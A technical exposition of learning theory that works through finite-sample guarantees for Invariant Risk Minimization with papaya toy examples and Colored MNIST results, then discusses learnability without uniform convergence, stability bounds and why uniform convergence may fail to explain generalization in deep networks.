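Suppose that half of all papayas are tasty, and that each papaya is soft or firm and has a green or red sticker. On each of two equally weighted islands, softness matches taste (soft if tasty, firm if not) for 75% of the fruit. The sticker matches taste (green if tasty, red if not) for 90% of the fruit on the first island and 80% on the second. For papayas of the same taste, softness and sticker are independent. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses the same numbers for images and colours.

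The label y is 1 for a tasty papaya and -1 for a bad one, the prediction h(x) can be any number, and the loss is (h(x) - y)² / 2. On a third island, the sticker matches taste for only 10% of the fruit.

| Predictor | Soft, green | Soft, red | Firm, green | Firm, red | Risk, first two islands | Risk, third island |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mixture risk | 0.89 | -0.31 | 0.31 | -0.89 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
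| Softness only | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With enough data, ERM returns the first predictor, which relies mostly on the sticker. On the third island, this predictor does worse than always outputting 0, which has a risk of 0.5.

The sticker's changing reliability shows up when the predictor is multiplied by a number w. Let g(h, z) be the derivative of the loss of w × h on example z with respect to w, taken at w = 1. For this loss it equals h(x)(h(x) - y). Its expected value under D_e is the slope of the risk in environment e. If the slope is negative, a slightly bolder version of h would do better there, and if it is positive, a more timid version would. The invariance penalty is the mixture average of the squared slopes:

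J(h) = pi_1 ( E_D1[g(h, z)] )² + ... + pi_k ( E_Dk[g(h, z)] )².

The sticker predictor has a slope of -0.042 on the first island, where it gives the sticker too little weight, and +0.042 on the second, where it gives the sticker too much. Its penalty is 0.0018. The softness predictor has a slope of 0 on both islands and a penalty of 0.

The slopes of the sticker predictor cancel because, in a class that contains all rescaled versions of its rules, the rule with the lowest mixture risk must have an average slope of zero. The penalty squares each slope before averaging, so the cancellation can't hide the disagreement between islands.

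Arjovsky and colleagues started from a more ambitious condition. They split the predictor into a representation of the input and a classifier that acts on it, and called the representation invariant if the same classifier is optimal for it in every environment. Finding such a representation requires solving one optimization problem inside another, so in practice they reduced the classifier to a single number, w. For a convex loss, the risk has zero slope at w = 1 exactly when no rescaling would lower it.

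Ahuja and colleagues study the version with a slack s, where the goal is to find the rule with the lowest mixture risk L(h) among the rules in H with J(h) ≤ s. (They write R for L, R' for J and epsilon for s.) The learner knows neither L nor J, so it estimates both from the sample.

### Turning the penalty into an average loss

The sample average of the loss estimates L as usual. For J, the product trick replaces each squared slope with the expected value of g(h, z) g(h, z'), where z and z' are independent draws from the same D_e. Averaging over environments makes J(h) the expected value of a paired loss, and Ahuja and colleagues apply the textbook definition to it with new inputs:

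| Input | For the risk L | For the penalty J |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | examples z | triples (e, z, z') |
| Hypothesis class | H | H |
| Loss | l(h, z) | g(h, z) g(h, z') |
| Distribution | the mixture D_pi | draw e with probability pi_e, then z and z' independently from D_e |

Both members of a pair have to come from the same environment. If the learner paired examples from the whole mixture at random, the expected product would be the square of the average slope, which is 0 for the sticker predictor.

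The learner then pairs off the m examples within each environment and averages the products over the m/2 pairs to get J_S(h). The paired set is eta-representative if |J_S(h) - J(h)| ≤ eta for every h in H. J_S(h) can be negative, but this is not a problem.

### From representative sets to a guarantee

The learner accepts the rules with J_S(h) ≤ s and returns the accepted rule with the smallest empirical risk. The danger is that a small error in J_S moves a rule across the line at s. Let kappa be the smallest distance between s and the penalty of any rule in H:

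kappa = min over h in H of |J(h) - s|.

According to Lemma 2 of Ahuja and colleagues, if kappa > 0 and the paired set is (kappa/2)-representative, the learner accepts exactly the rules with J(h) ≤ s.

- If J(h) ≤ s, then J(h) ≤ s - kappa, because no penalty lies closer to s than kappa. So J_S(h) ≤ s - kappa/2, and the learner accepts h.
- If J(h) > s, then J(h) ≥ s + kappa. So J_S(h) ≥ s + kappa/2, and the learner rejects h.

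Lemma 3 adds the risk. Suppose that the original training set is also (nu/2)-representative for the ordinary loss. Let h* be the rule with the lowest mixture risk among those with J(h) ≤ s, and h_S the rule that the learner returns. Then J(h_S) ≤ s and

L(h_S) ≤ L_S(h_S) + nu/2 ≤ L_S(h*) + nu/2 ≤ L(h*) + nu.

This is the chain from the ERM lemma, but the middle step now depends on Lemma 2. The learner minimizes only over accepted rules, so it is guaranteed to do at least as well as h* on the sample only if it accepted h*. The outer steps hold even though the accepted rules depend on the data, because the training set is representative for all of H. The printed statement of Lemma 3 gives the final margin as epsilon, the slack, but the proof gives nu.

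Proposition 2 turns the lemmas into a sample size. Suppose that losses lie between -c and c and the derivatives g between -B and B. A product of two derivatives then lies between -B² and B², a range of 2B². With m/2 pairs, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give

P( some h has |J_S(h) - J(h)| > kappa/2 ) ≤ 2|H| exp( -m kappa² / (16 B⁴) ).

The corresponding bound for the risk is 2|H| exp( -m nu² / (8 c²) ). Allowing each failure a probability of delta/2 gives

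m ≥ max( 16 B⁴ / kappa², 8 c² / nu² ) × ln(4|H| / delta).

The same examples can serve for both estimates, since the union bound doesn't need the two failures to be independent.

For c = B = 1, 1,000 rules, delta = 0.01, nu = 0.1 and kappa = 0.02, the formula gives about 516,000 examples. ERM needs 9,765 to come within 0.1 of the best rule in the class. Nearly all of the difference comes from the small value of kappa, and halving kappa would quadruple the 516,000. Kappa can't exceed the slack s if any rule satisfies the constraint, because penalties are never negative, so a small s means a small kappa.

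The proof of Lemma 2 still works if every J_S(h) is accurate to within any distance smaller than kappa, instead of kappa/2. Choosing a distance close to kappa reduces the required sample size by a factor of nearly four, to about 129,000.

In a class containing only the two papaya predictors, the penalties are 0 and 0.0018, so the best slack and kappa are both 0.0009. The derivatives reach 1.68 in absolute value. Proposition 2 then gives a sample size of about a billion for telling the two rules apart.

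Estimating the slopes directly takes far fewer examples, as is usual for means near zero. With 93,000 examples from each island, all four estimated slopes are within 0.012 of their true values with probability at least 0.99. The estimated penalty is then at most 0.00014 for the softness predictor and at least 0.00092 for the sticker predictor, so the learner accepts the softness predictor and rejects the sticker predictor.

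### Are the pairs independent?

The proof treats the m/2 pairs as independent draws from the pair distribution, but pairs matched within a pooled sample are not exactly independent. Suppose that four examples come from two equally likely environments and that each environment supplies an even number, as Ahuja and colleagues assume for simplicity. Eight of the 16 possible sequences of environments satisfy this. In six of the eight, each environment supplies two examples, so the two pairs come from different environments with probability 3/4. For two independent pairs, the probability would be 1/2.

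The m examples fix the environment counts before the pairing starts, so the environments' shares of the pairs vary less than they would among independent pairs. This should help the estimate if anything, but Hoeffding's inequality for independent pairs doesn't cover this case.

A learner who controls the sampling can avoid the problem by drawing an environment and then two examples from it, m/2 times over. With a pooled sample, a different way of matching works:

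1. Take the first k examples as the first members of k pairs. They are independent draws from the mixture, so their environments have the right probabilities.
2. Give each of them the next unused example from the same environment among the remaining data. This partner is a fresh draw from D_e, so the pair follows the pair distribution, and the pairs are independent.

This fails only if some environment runs out of partners, so the second group has to be a little larger than the first. For two equally weighted environments and 258,000 pairs, 2,810 extra examples keep the probability of failure, which is added to delta, below 0.001. They raise the sample size by about half a percent. Rare environments need a larger reserve, because their counts vary more in proportion to their size. The method also works when the counts are odd.

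### Doing without the gap

Kappa is a more serious problem. It depends on the true penalties, so the learner can't calculate it beforehand. In most infinite classes it is zero, and Proposition 2 then guarantees nothing. This happens because J usually equals s for some rule if it changes continuously with the rule's parameters and takes values on both sides of s.

The learner can do without kappa by accepting some blur at the boundary. Write H(t) for the set of rules in H with J(h) ≤ t, and suppose that the paired set is eta-representative. If J(h) ≤ s - eta, then J_S(h) ≤ s, so the learner accepts h. If the learner accepts h, then J(h) ≤ J_S(h) + eta ≤ s + eta. Together,

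H(s - eta) ⊆ accepted rules ⊆ H(s + eta).

If the training set is also (nu/2)-representative for the ordinary loss, the chain of inequalities from Lemma 3 gives J(h_S) ≤ s + eta and L(h_S) ≤ L(h) + nu for every h in H(s - eta). The returned rule may violate the constraint by up to eta, and its risk is compared only with that of rules that satisfy the constraint by a margin of at least eta. With the earlier settings and eta = 0.01, this requires the same 516,000 examples, and it holds whatever the values of the penalties. If s is smaller than eta, H(s - eta) is empty and the risk guarantee applies to no rules.

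Ahuja and colleagues use nearly the same inclusions in Proposition 15, for infinite classes such as neural networks with bounded weights. The learner accepts rules with a penalty of up to s + eta on the sample, so that it competes with every rule that satisfies the original constraint. The returned rule may therefore have a true penalty of up to s + 2 eta. They cover the parameter space with a fine grid, so the sample size grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

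The returned rule's risk must also be no more than nu below L(h*), because a rule that breaks the constraint can have a lower risk than any rule that satisfies it. To ensure this, the proposition assumes that H(s + eta) shrinks towards H(s) as eta shrinks. The assumption gives no rate, so the proposition guarantees that a small enough eta exists without giving its value, and this guarantee can't be turned into a number of examples.

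### When the invariant rule is the right one

If the paired set is representative, the learner's rule has a small penalty, but this doesn't guarantee that the rule does well in an unseen environment. Ahuja and colleagues give conditions under which it does for the squared loss. Suppose that, given some representation of the input, the label has the same mean and variance in every environment, and that in at least one environment the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Then the predictor that outputs this mean has the lowest worst-environment risk, because its risk equals the label's variance in every environment and no predictor can do better in that one environment.

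The papayas satisfy these conditions if softness matches taste for 75% of the fruit on every island and the stickers on some island are placed at random. On that island, no rule can beat the softness predictor.

Proposition 4 deals with covariate shift, where the label's mean given the whole input is the same in every environment. If H contains the rule m that outputs this mean, m has the lowest risk everywhere and a penalty of zero. ERM comes within nu of it with 8c²/nu² × ln(2|H|/delta) examples. IRM needs

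max( 8c²/nu² × ln(4|H|/delta), 16B⁴/s² × ln(4/delta) ).

The main text has ln(2/delta) in the second term, but the proof gives ln(4/delta). Kappa disappears because the learner no longer has to classify every rule correctly. It only has to accept m, and accepting some rules with large penalties does no harm when m is the best rule in the class.

The second term doesn't depend on |H|, so Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the two methods need about the same number of examples for large classes. With the earlier settings and s = 0.02, the second term is about 240,000, and the first reaches that size only when H has about 10^127 rules. A class whose rules are each described by seven 64-bit numbers already has more.

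Proposition 5 covers the case where IRM should outperform ERM. The label is a weighted sum of hidden causes plus noise. The input is a linear scrambling of these causes and other variables, which may be effects of the label or share a cause with the noise. The target t is the linear rule that uses only the causes. ERM does not recover t even with unlimited data, because the gradient of the mixture risk at t is a weighted average of the correlations between the input and the noise. This average is zero only for exceptional mixture weights.

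For IRM with slack s/2, the proposition states that

m > 16 B⁴ / s² × ln(2|H| / delta)

examples put every returned weight vector within sqrt(s) of t. The paired set is then (s/2)-representative, so any accepted rule has J(h) ≤ s. The rest of the proof shows that no rule farther than sqrt(s) from t has such a small penalty. Write u = h - t, let M_e be the matrix of average products of the inputs in environment e, and let c_e be the average of the input times the noise. Then

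J(h) = 4 × sum over e of pi_e ( h · (M_e u - c_e) )².

If the vectors M_e u - c_e point in enough different directions, h can't be nearly perpendicular to all of them, and the penalty has to be large. The proof therefore assumes that the environments are diverse, which requires at least 2n environments for n inputs, and a number of order n^p if the label is a polynomial of degree p in the causes. The proof also excludes rules close to zero, because a rule that always outputs 0 has a penalty of 0. Similarly, Tang and Liu (2024) point out in *CRIC* that a constant representation is perfectly invariant but of little use for prediction.

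Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in an earlier version of the proof, and according to the erratum, the main findings survive the fix. The corrected version still has two problems. The diversity assumption in the main text lacks a factor of 1/omega that the proof uses, where omega is the lower bound on the squared length of the weight vectors in H. The formula for B also omits the 2 that comes from differentiating a square. Restoring it multiplies the sample size by 16, because the sample size depends on the fourth power of B.

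The assumption also rules out small values of s. The noise is independent of the causes, so t · c_e = 0 in every environment. In the direction of t, the vectors M_e u - c_e therefore have only the component that comes from M_e u, and it shrinks along with u. The diversity assumption, however, requires a fixed minimum strength in every direction as soon as |u|² reaches s. Comparing the two gives

s ≥ 1 / (4 omega Lambda²),

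where Lambda is the largest eigenvalue of any M_e. With omega = Lambda = 1, s has to be at least 0.25, and the proposition guarantees a distance of 0.5 from t at best. So it doesn't prove that IRM converges to t as the data grow and the slack shrinks.

The square-root rate is still plausible close to t. There the penalty is approximately

4 × sum over e of pi_e ( u · (M_e t - c_e) )²,

which grows in proportion to |u|² if the vectors M_e t - c_e span the input space. A rule near t with a penalty of at most s then lies within a constant times sqrt(s) of it, but the constant depends on the environments.

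### Colored MNIST

Ahuja and colleagues tested both methods on versions of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green that Arjovsky and colleagues devised. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The learner trains on two environments, and the researchers measure its error in a third, where the link between colour and label is reversed. The versions differ in how this link arises.

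- Under covariate shift, the labels are correct, and the researchers keep or discard images so that colour and digit go together.
- In the anti-causal version, they flip 25% of the labels at random and then colour each image according to its final label. The colour matches the label for 90% and 80% of the training images and 10% of the test images.
- In the confounded version, the colour depends on the random flips instead of the label.
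- The hybrid version uses the anti-causal method for 80% of the images and the confounded one for the rest.

The table gives average test errors in percent over ten runs.

| Version | ERM, 5,000 examples | IRM, 5,000 examples | ERM, 60,000 examples | IRM, 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 23.9 | 28.9 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| Anti-causal | 75.2 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 32.8 |
| Confounded | 67.9 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
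| Hybrid | 62.9 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 32.8 |

Under covariate shift, neither method is consistently better. IRM did better at 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and ERM at the other sizes. In the other versions, more data hardly helps ERM. IRM also gains nothing at 5,000 examples, which is consistent with its need to estimate a small penalty accurately. Even with 60,000 examples, IRM's error stays above the 25% of a rule that reads the digits perfectly and ignores colour. In the confounded version, IRM is only a little better than guessing.

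These experiments follow the pattern the theory predicts, but they don't test the theorems directly. The learner was a neural network trained with a classification loss, and Ahuja and colleagues could not extend Proposition 5 to that loss. The training objective also added a multiple of the penalty to the risk instead of imposing a slack. Their regression experiments are closer to the linear model, but they use ten inputs and two environments, while the theory requires at least 20 environments. In the anti-causal regression experiments, the squared distance to the target stopped improving at about 0.54 for IRM and 0.77 for ERM.

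### When the penalty misses the instability

Kamath and colleagues found cases where the failure comes from the penalty itself. In a modified papaya example, softness matches taste for 90% of the fruit, and the sticker matches taste for 80% on the first island, 75% on the second and, as before, 10% on the third. One predictor outputs 0.96 for soft papayas with green stickers, 0.29 for soft ones with red stickers, −0.29 for firm ones with green stickers and −0.96 for firm ones with red stickers. Its slope is zero on both training islands, even though it uses the sticker.

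| Predictor | First island | Second island | Third island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mixture risk (ERM) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Softness only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero penalty, uses the sticker | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The slope is an average over all papayas, so errors in opposite directions can cancel within one island. On the first island, papayas whose softness and sticker agree contribute 0.0069 to the slope, and the others contribute -0.0069. The predictor would fail the original condition of Arjovsky and colleagues, because a more flexible classifier could correct the two groups separately.

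IRM with the penalty selects this predictor over the softness one, because both satisfy the constraint and this one has the lower training risk. On the third island it does worse than ERM. No amount of data can prevent this, since the penalty is exactly zero under the true distributions. Adding islands doesn't help either, as long as the sticker matches taste for more than about 72% of the training fruit on average. The slope is a linear function of the sticker's reliability, so if it is zero at two values, it is zero at all of them.

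When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding images, IRM did about as badly as ERM instead of worse. They point out that the linear theory doesn't cover this example, because flipping a sign is not the same as adding independent noise. A possible answer is to allow more flexible classifiers. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) set up a game in which each environment adjusts its own classifier to lower its own risk, but all environments predict with the average of the classifiers. They proved that the equilibria of this game are exactly the invariant predictors, for any set of classifiers closed under addition and scaling.

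Even a truly invariant predictor can be the wrong choice. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two predictors both satisfy the original condition on every island. The first always has risk 0.47, and the second has risk 0.47 + 0.09 theta, where theta varies between islands. If theta is negative on every training island, IRM picks the second predictor, although it has a higher risk than the first wherever theta is positive.

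They also showed that IRM without slack is extremely fragile. If the softness reliabilities on the training islands are 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% instead of exactly 75%, as a finite sample might suggest, the only predictor with no penalty always outputs 0. The slack that Ahuja and colleagues introduced addresses this. On those three islands, the softness predictor has a penalty of about 0.00002. If the sticker matches taste for about 90%, 80% and 70% of the fruit, the ERM predictor has a penalty of about 0.0027, so many values of s would allow the softness predictor and rule out the ERM predictor.

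### Flexible models and few environments

A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, which makes the penalty ineffective. If h(x) = y on every training example, every derivative g is zero, and so is J_S(h), whatever features the network uses. A paired set can't be representative for a class that contains such rules unless their true penalties are also small. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) proved more generally that if the total training risk is at most r, every squared derivative is at most r times a constant that depends on the predictor. They add that the problem is worse when the training environments are alike, because a predictor can then rely on an unstable feature and still have a low risk in all of them.

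Their remedy is to square before averaging instead of after, which replaces the squared slope with the expected value of g(h, z)². This expected value is never smaller than the squared slope, and it is an ordinary average loss, so the definition applies to it without any pairs. But it also includes the random variation of g within an environment. In the first papaya example, the expected value is 0.19 on both islands for the softness predictor, and 0.10 and 0.18 for the sticker predictor, so it would favour the sticker predictor.

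Yoshida and Slavakis therefore also extrapolate. They choose environment weights that maximize the penalty, and they allow negative weights, which imitate environments more extreme than those in the data. With weights of 2 and -1, the sticker predictor's penalty rises to 0.26, while the softness predictor's stays at 0.19. They report that their method is more accurate than other IRM variants on synthetic data and four image data sets.

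They made these changes because variants of IRM often fail to beat well-tuned ERM, as a large comparison by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz found in 2020. Ahuja and colleagues reply that people labelled the images in most of those data sets, so the label probably depends on the image in the same way in every environment. That is close to covariate shift, where they expect no advantage from IRM. They also suspect that some of the environments, such as photographs and sketches, have too little in common for comparing them to help.

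### Later finite-sample results

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) makes the gap explicit in a different setting, where the learner selects a subset of the input features. It proves that, under two conditions on the environments, a subset is invariant exactly when it contains all direct causes of the label and none of its effects. Several subsets usually qualify, and the direct causes alone form the smallest. The guarantee of finding the right subsets from a finite sample requires a margin, as Proposition 2 requires kappa. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) considers a learner that chooses among models built on candidate subsets, and bounds its error in a new environment. The bound combines the models' sampling errors with margins between their risks.

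*PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (2022) treats the training environments as a random sample from a family of linear models that differ through interventions on their variables. With n variables, on the order of n⁴/delta environments are enough for representations that are approximately invariant in training to remain so in a new environment with probability at least 1 - delta. For ten variables and delta = 0.1, that is 100,000 environments, ignoring constant factors, each with enough examples to measure the invariance.

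## When learning works without a representative set

A representative training set guarantees that ERM does well, but ERM can also do well on a sample that is far from representative. In some kinds of problems, but not others, a learner can succeed reliably even on a class for which no sample size makes representative sets likely.

### Yes-or-no rules

A class is learnable if some learner, not necessarily ERM, achieves a true loss within epsilon of the best rule in the class with probability at least 1 - delta, using a sample size that depends on epsilon and delta but not on the distribution. By the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, a class of yes-or-no rules under the 0-1 loss is learnable if and only if it has the uniform convergence property, which holds if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

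A finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence by the ghost-sample argument, and uniform convergence implies learnability by the ERM lemma. A proof of the converse, that learnability implies a finite VC dimension, has to cover every possible learner. The earlier argument about infinite VC dimension used a uniform distribution over 2m shattered inputs. The same distribution works here if a fair coin decides each label before the learner sees any data. Some rule in H still has a risk of 0, but at least half of the inputs are outside the sample, and on those any learner is right only half of the time on average. Its expected risk is therefore at least 1/4, so for some labelling its risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If the VC dimension is infinite, this happens for every m.

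Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that a similar equivalence holds for regression with the absolute or squared loss. It fails for some other learning problems, such as those with the adversarially robust loss, where a class with a VC dimension of 1 can be robustly learnable without uniform convergence.

### When there are many possible labels

With many labels, the equivalence can fail even under the 0-1 loss. Suppose an orchard has a million numbered papaya trees, and someone has hung tags on a set A of them. Each tag lists all the tagged trees. The learner has to predict what is on each tree, either a particular list or nothing. For each possible set A, H contains one rule, which predicts the list A on the trees in A and nothing on the others. This example adapts a construction from the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David.

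A learner that finds a single tag knows the whole answer. The only question is what to do after finding none, and two learners that both carry out ERM can answer it differently:

- The cautious one predicts that no tree has a tag. It errs by more than epsilon only if the tagged trees have a probability above epsilon and the sample missed them all, which has a probability of at most exp(-epsilon m). For epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, 93 trees are enough, however large the orchard.
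- The reckless one predicts that every tree outside the sample has a tag. This also fits the sample perfectly. If there are no tags and D is uniform, then after 1,000 trees it is wrong about at least 99.9% of the orchard.

The reckless learner's rule belongs to H, so the sample is not ε-representative for any ε below 0.999. In an infinite orchard, no sample size would make representative sets likely, but 93 trees would still be enough for the cautious learner.

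The failure depends on the huge number of labels. With k labels, the sample sizes for learning and for uniform convergence differ by at most a factor of order log k. Both depend on the Natarajan dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the rules can choose freely between two labels at each input. For the orchard this dimension is 1, but k is about 2 to the power of a million.

With unlimited labels, a finite Natarajan dimension does not guarantee learnability, as Nataly Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022. According to *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026), the right measure is the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension. It requires only a collection of labellings in which each one can change its label at any single input and remain in the collection, whereas the Natarajan dimension requires a free choice between two labels at every input. On two inputs, the labellings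 (1,2), (3,2), (3,4), (5,4), (5,6) and (1,6) form such a collection, though no two labels at the first input combine freely with two at the second. When some rule makes no errors, the best known sample size for learning grows like the DS dimension to the power 1.5, while the lower bound grows in proportion to the dimension.

### A convex problem

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir, Nathan Srebro and Karthik Sridharan found in 2010 that learning can also succeed without uniform convergence in convex optimization, where the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the rule's parameters. The textbook includes an example as an exercise.

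Each papaya comes with a list x of d measurements, and the learner wants a single typical list w. Both lists, treated as vectors, have length at most 1. Some measurements go unrecorded, so let s_i be 1 if the record includes measurement i and 0 otherwise. The loss counts only the recorded ones:

l(w, (x, s)) = s_1 (x_1 - w_1)² + ... + s_d (x_d - w_d)².

Suppose that all measurements are truly 0 and that each has a probability of 1/2 of being in the record. The list with a 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere then has a true risk of 1/2, but its empirical risk is 0 if measurement j is missing from the record of every papaya in the sample. With 20 papayas, a given measurement is missing from every record with probability about one in a million. With ten million measurements, at least one is missing from every record with probability 0.9999. The sample is then no better than 0.5-representative, and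 an ERM learner that breaks ties badly can return the corresponding list. The sample size for uniform convergence grows like log d, where d is the number of measurements, so with infinitely many measurements no sample is large enough.

Regularized loss minimization solves the problem. It chooses the w that minimizes L_S(w) + lambda |w|², where |w| is the length of w and lambda is a small positive number. In the example, a nonzero entry adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so the method returns all zeros, which is correct. To show that it works for every distribution, we need an argument that doesn't use representative sets.

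### Stability

A learner is stable if changing one training example has little effect on its output. Write A(S) for the rule that the learner returns on S, and S_i for the training set with z_i replaced by a fresh example. Then

E[ L_D(A(S)) - L_S(A(S)) ] = E[ l(A(S_i), z_i) - l(A(S), z_i) ],

where the right-hand side also averages over i. The rule A(S_i) was built without z_i, so its loss on z_i is the loss on a new example, and its average is the expected true risk. The second term averages to the expected empirical risk. The gap is thus exactly the advantage that the learner gains on an example by having trained on it. The rest of H doesn't appear in the equation at all.

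For regularized loss minimization, this advantage is small. Suppose the loss is convex and rho-Lipschitz in w, and let u and v be the outputs on S and S_i.

- Because of the penalty, moving from the minimizer u to v raises the objective on S by at least lambda |u - v|².
- The objectives on S and S_i differ only in one example, which has weight 1/m, and v minimizes the second one. So moving from u to v raises the objective on S by at most 2 rho |u - v| / m.

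Together, |u - v| ≤ 2 rho / (lambda m), so the loss on any example changes by at most 2 rho² / (lambda m). The minimizer's empirical risk is at most L_S(w*) + lambda |w*|² for any fixed w*, and taking expectations gives

E[ L_D(A(S)) ] ≤ L_D(w*) + lambda |w*|² + 2 rho² / (lambda m).

For the incomplete records, rho is 4 and |w*| is at most 1. With lambda = 0.05 and 12,800 papayas, the expected risk is within 0.1 of the best possible, whatever the number of measurements.

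Stability alone isn't sufficient, because a learner that ignores the data and always returns the same rule is perfectly stable. The learner also has to fit the sample, and a larger lambda makes it more stable but worse at fitting. The four researchers proved that stability is necessary too: if a problem is learnable, it can be learned by a stable learner that comes closer to minimizing the empirical risk as the sample grows.

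This guarantee is about the average over samples. To bound the probability of a bad sample, researchers usually assume uniform stability, which means that replacing any one example changes the loss at any test point by at most gamma. In 2002 Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff obtained a margin of order gamma sqrt(m ln(1/delta)). For m = 10,000, gamma = 0.01 and delta = 0.01, this is 2.1, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, traces a series of improvements that ended in August 2026 with a margin of order

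gamma ln(1/delta) + sqrt( ln(1/delta) / m ),

or 0.067 for the same numbers, leaving out constants. Dewasurendra also proved that neither term can be dropped. The proof builds a uniformly stable learner with exponentially many random features, so that in rare samples one feature reaches an extreme value and makes the empirical risk much too low. A sharper guarantee for a real training method therefore has to use more than gamma and the range of the loss.

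### Deep networks

Neural networks usually have more adjustable weights than training examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks can fit even random labels perfectly, so a training set can't be representative for the class of all functions such a network can compute. But the same networks predict new cases well when trained on real labels.

Many researchers responded by studying a smaller class of rules. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce the training loss, reaches only a few of the rules the network could represent. They hoped that a class limited to those rules, for instance by a bound on how far the weights move from their starting values, would have uniform convergence.

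Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first checked how such bounds behave as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time. The test error fell like m^(-0.43), but two published bounds grew at least like m^0.68, because the weights moved further with more examples to fit. The bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch. They then constructed problems in which no choice of class, however clever, helps.

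### The linear example

Their simplest problem uses a linear classifier. Suppose the newcomer takes 1,000 papayas and records 1,000,001 measurements of each. One measurement is useful and equals 0.063 for a tasty papaya and -0.063 for a bad one. The other million are noise, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.000032.

The label y is 1 for a tasty papaya and -1 for a bad one. The learner starts with all weights at 0 and takes one gradient step per papaya, so its final weight vector is the sum of y times the measurements over the training set. It predicts "tasty" if the weighted sum of a papaya's measurements is positive. The score is y times this weighted sum, and a prediction is correct if the score is positive. The table shows how the score arises for three kinds of papaya.

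| Papaya | Useful measurement | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| From the training set | 4 | 32 | about 36 |
| Mirror image of a training papaya | 4 | -32 | about -28 |

The rule is wrong about only 1 in 26,000 new papayas, because a new papaya's noise is unrelated to the weights and rarely outweighs the useful measurement. A training papaya's own noise is part of the weights, which adds the sum of the noise's squares, about 32, in favor of the correct taste. A mirror image of a training papaya has the same taste and useful measurement, but the signs of its noise are reversed, so the 32 counts against the correct taste and the rule is wrong about all 1,000 mirror images.

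Let S' be the set of mirror images of the papayas in S. Since the noise is symmetric, S' is exactly as likely a sample as S. The rule learned from S has a true risk of 0.00004 but an empirical risk of 1 on S', so S' is the "bad" dataset for that rule. Likewise, the rule learned from S' is wrong about every papaya in S.

The smallest class that a uniform convergence argument could use is the set of rules this learner returns. Nearly all of these rules are almost perfect. But for practically any sample S, the class contains the rule learned from S', so S is not ε-representative for any ε below 0.9999.

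A high-probability bound may ignore a set of samples with total probability up to delta, along with the rules learned from them. Each rule has its own bad dataset, so removing the problem would mean ignoring at least one sample from practically every mirrored pair. The two members of a pair are equally likely, so the ignored samples would need a total probability of about one half, which a small delta doesn't allow. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that for any delta up to 1/4, the largest remaining gap is almost 1.

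The usual bound based on the length of the weight vector fails too. The weights have length 6 sqrt(m), the inputs have length 5.7 and the training scores are about 36. These values bound the Rademacher complexity by 0.94 at every sample size, and the risk bound uses twice that number, which is more than 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were 60,000 of them, while its error on random new points kept falling as the training set grew. They conjecture that trained networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points.

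The fundamental theorem still holds. Linear rules with a million inputs have a VC dimension of about a million, so 1,000 examples are far too few for uniform convergence over all distributions. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability but may be unable to explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with an explicit penalty on the weights.

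### One-sided bounds

As with unbounded losses, the main danger for ERM is a bad rule with a low empirical risk. The bad datasets never produce one, although they do give good rules a very high empirical risk. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, September 2026) points out that the impossibility result therefore depends on measuring gaps in both directions. In the papaya example, the true risk of a typical learned rule exceeds its empirical risk on any sample by at most 0.00004.

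This isn't yet an explanation, since the one-sided gap is small only because every rule in the class already has a low true risk. A useful proof would have to establish the one-sided bound without assuming that. Nagarajan and Kolter remark that existing techniques bound both sides. These techniques include PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a rule drawn at random and grow with the distance between the probabilities used to draw it and probabilities fixed before the data arrived. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually stated for one side only, but Nagarajan and Kolter showed that they are also nearly vacuous in the example.

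One-sided convergence can also fail outright. In the orchard, the reckless learner's rule looks perfect and is almost always wrong.

### Replacing the learned rule

In 2020, Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proposed another approach, which they call derandomization. They compare the learned rule with a simpler surrogate, apply uniform convergence to the surrogates, and bound the difference between the two rules separately.

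For the papayas, a suitable surrogate keeps the weight on the useful measurement and sets the other million weights to 0. It belongs to a one-parameter class, for which 1,000 examples are more than enough. The learned rule and the surrogate disagree on 1 in 26,000 new papayas, so the learned rule's true risk is at most 0.00004 above the surrogate's.

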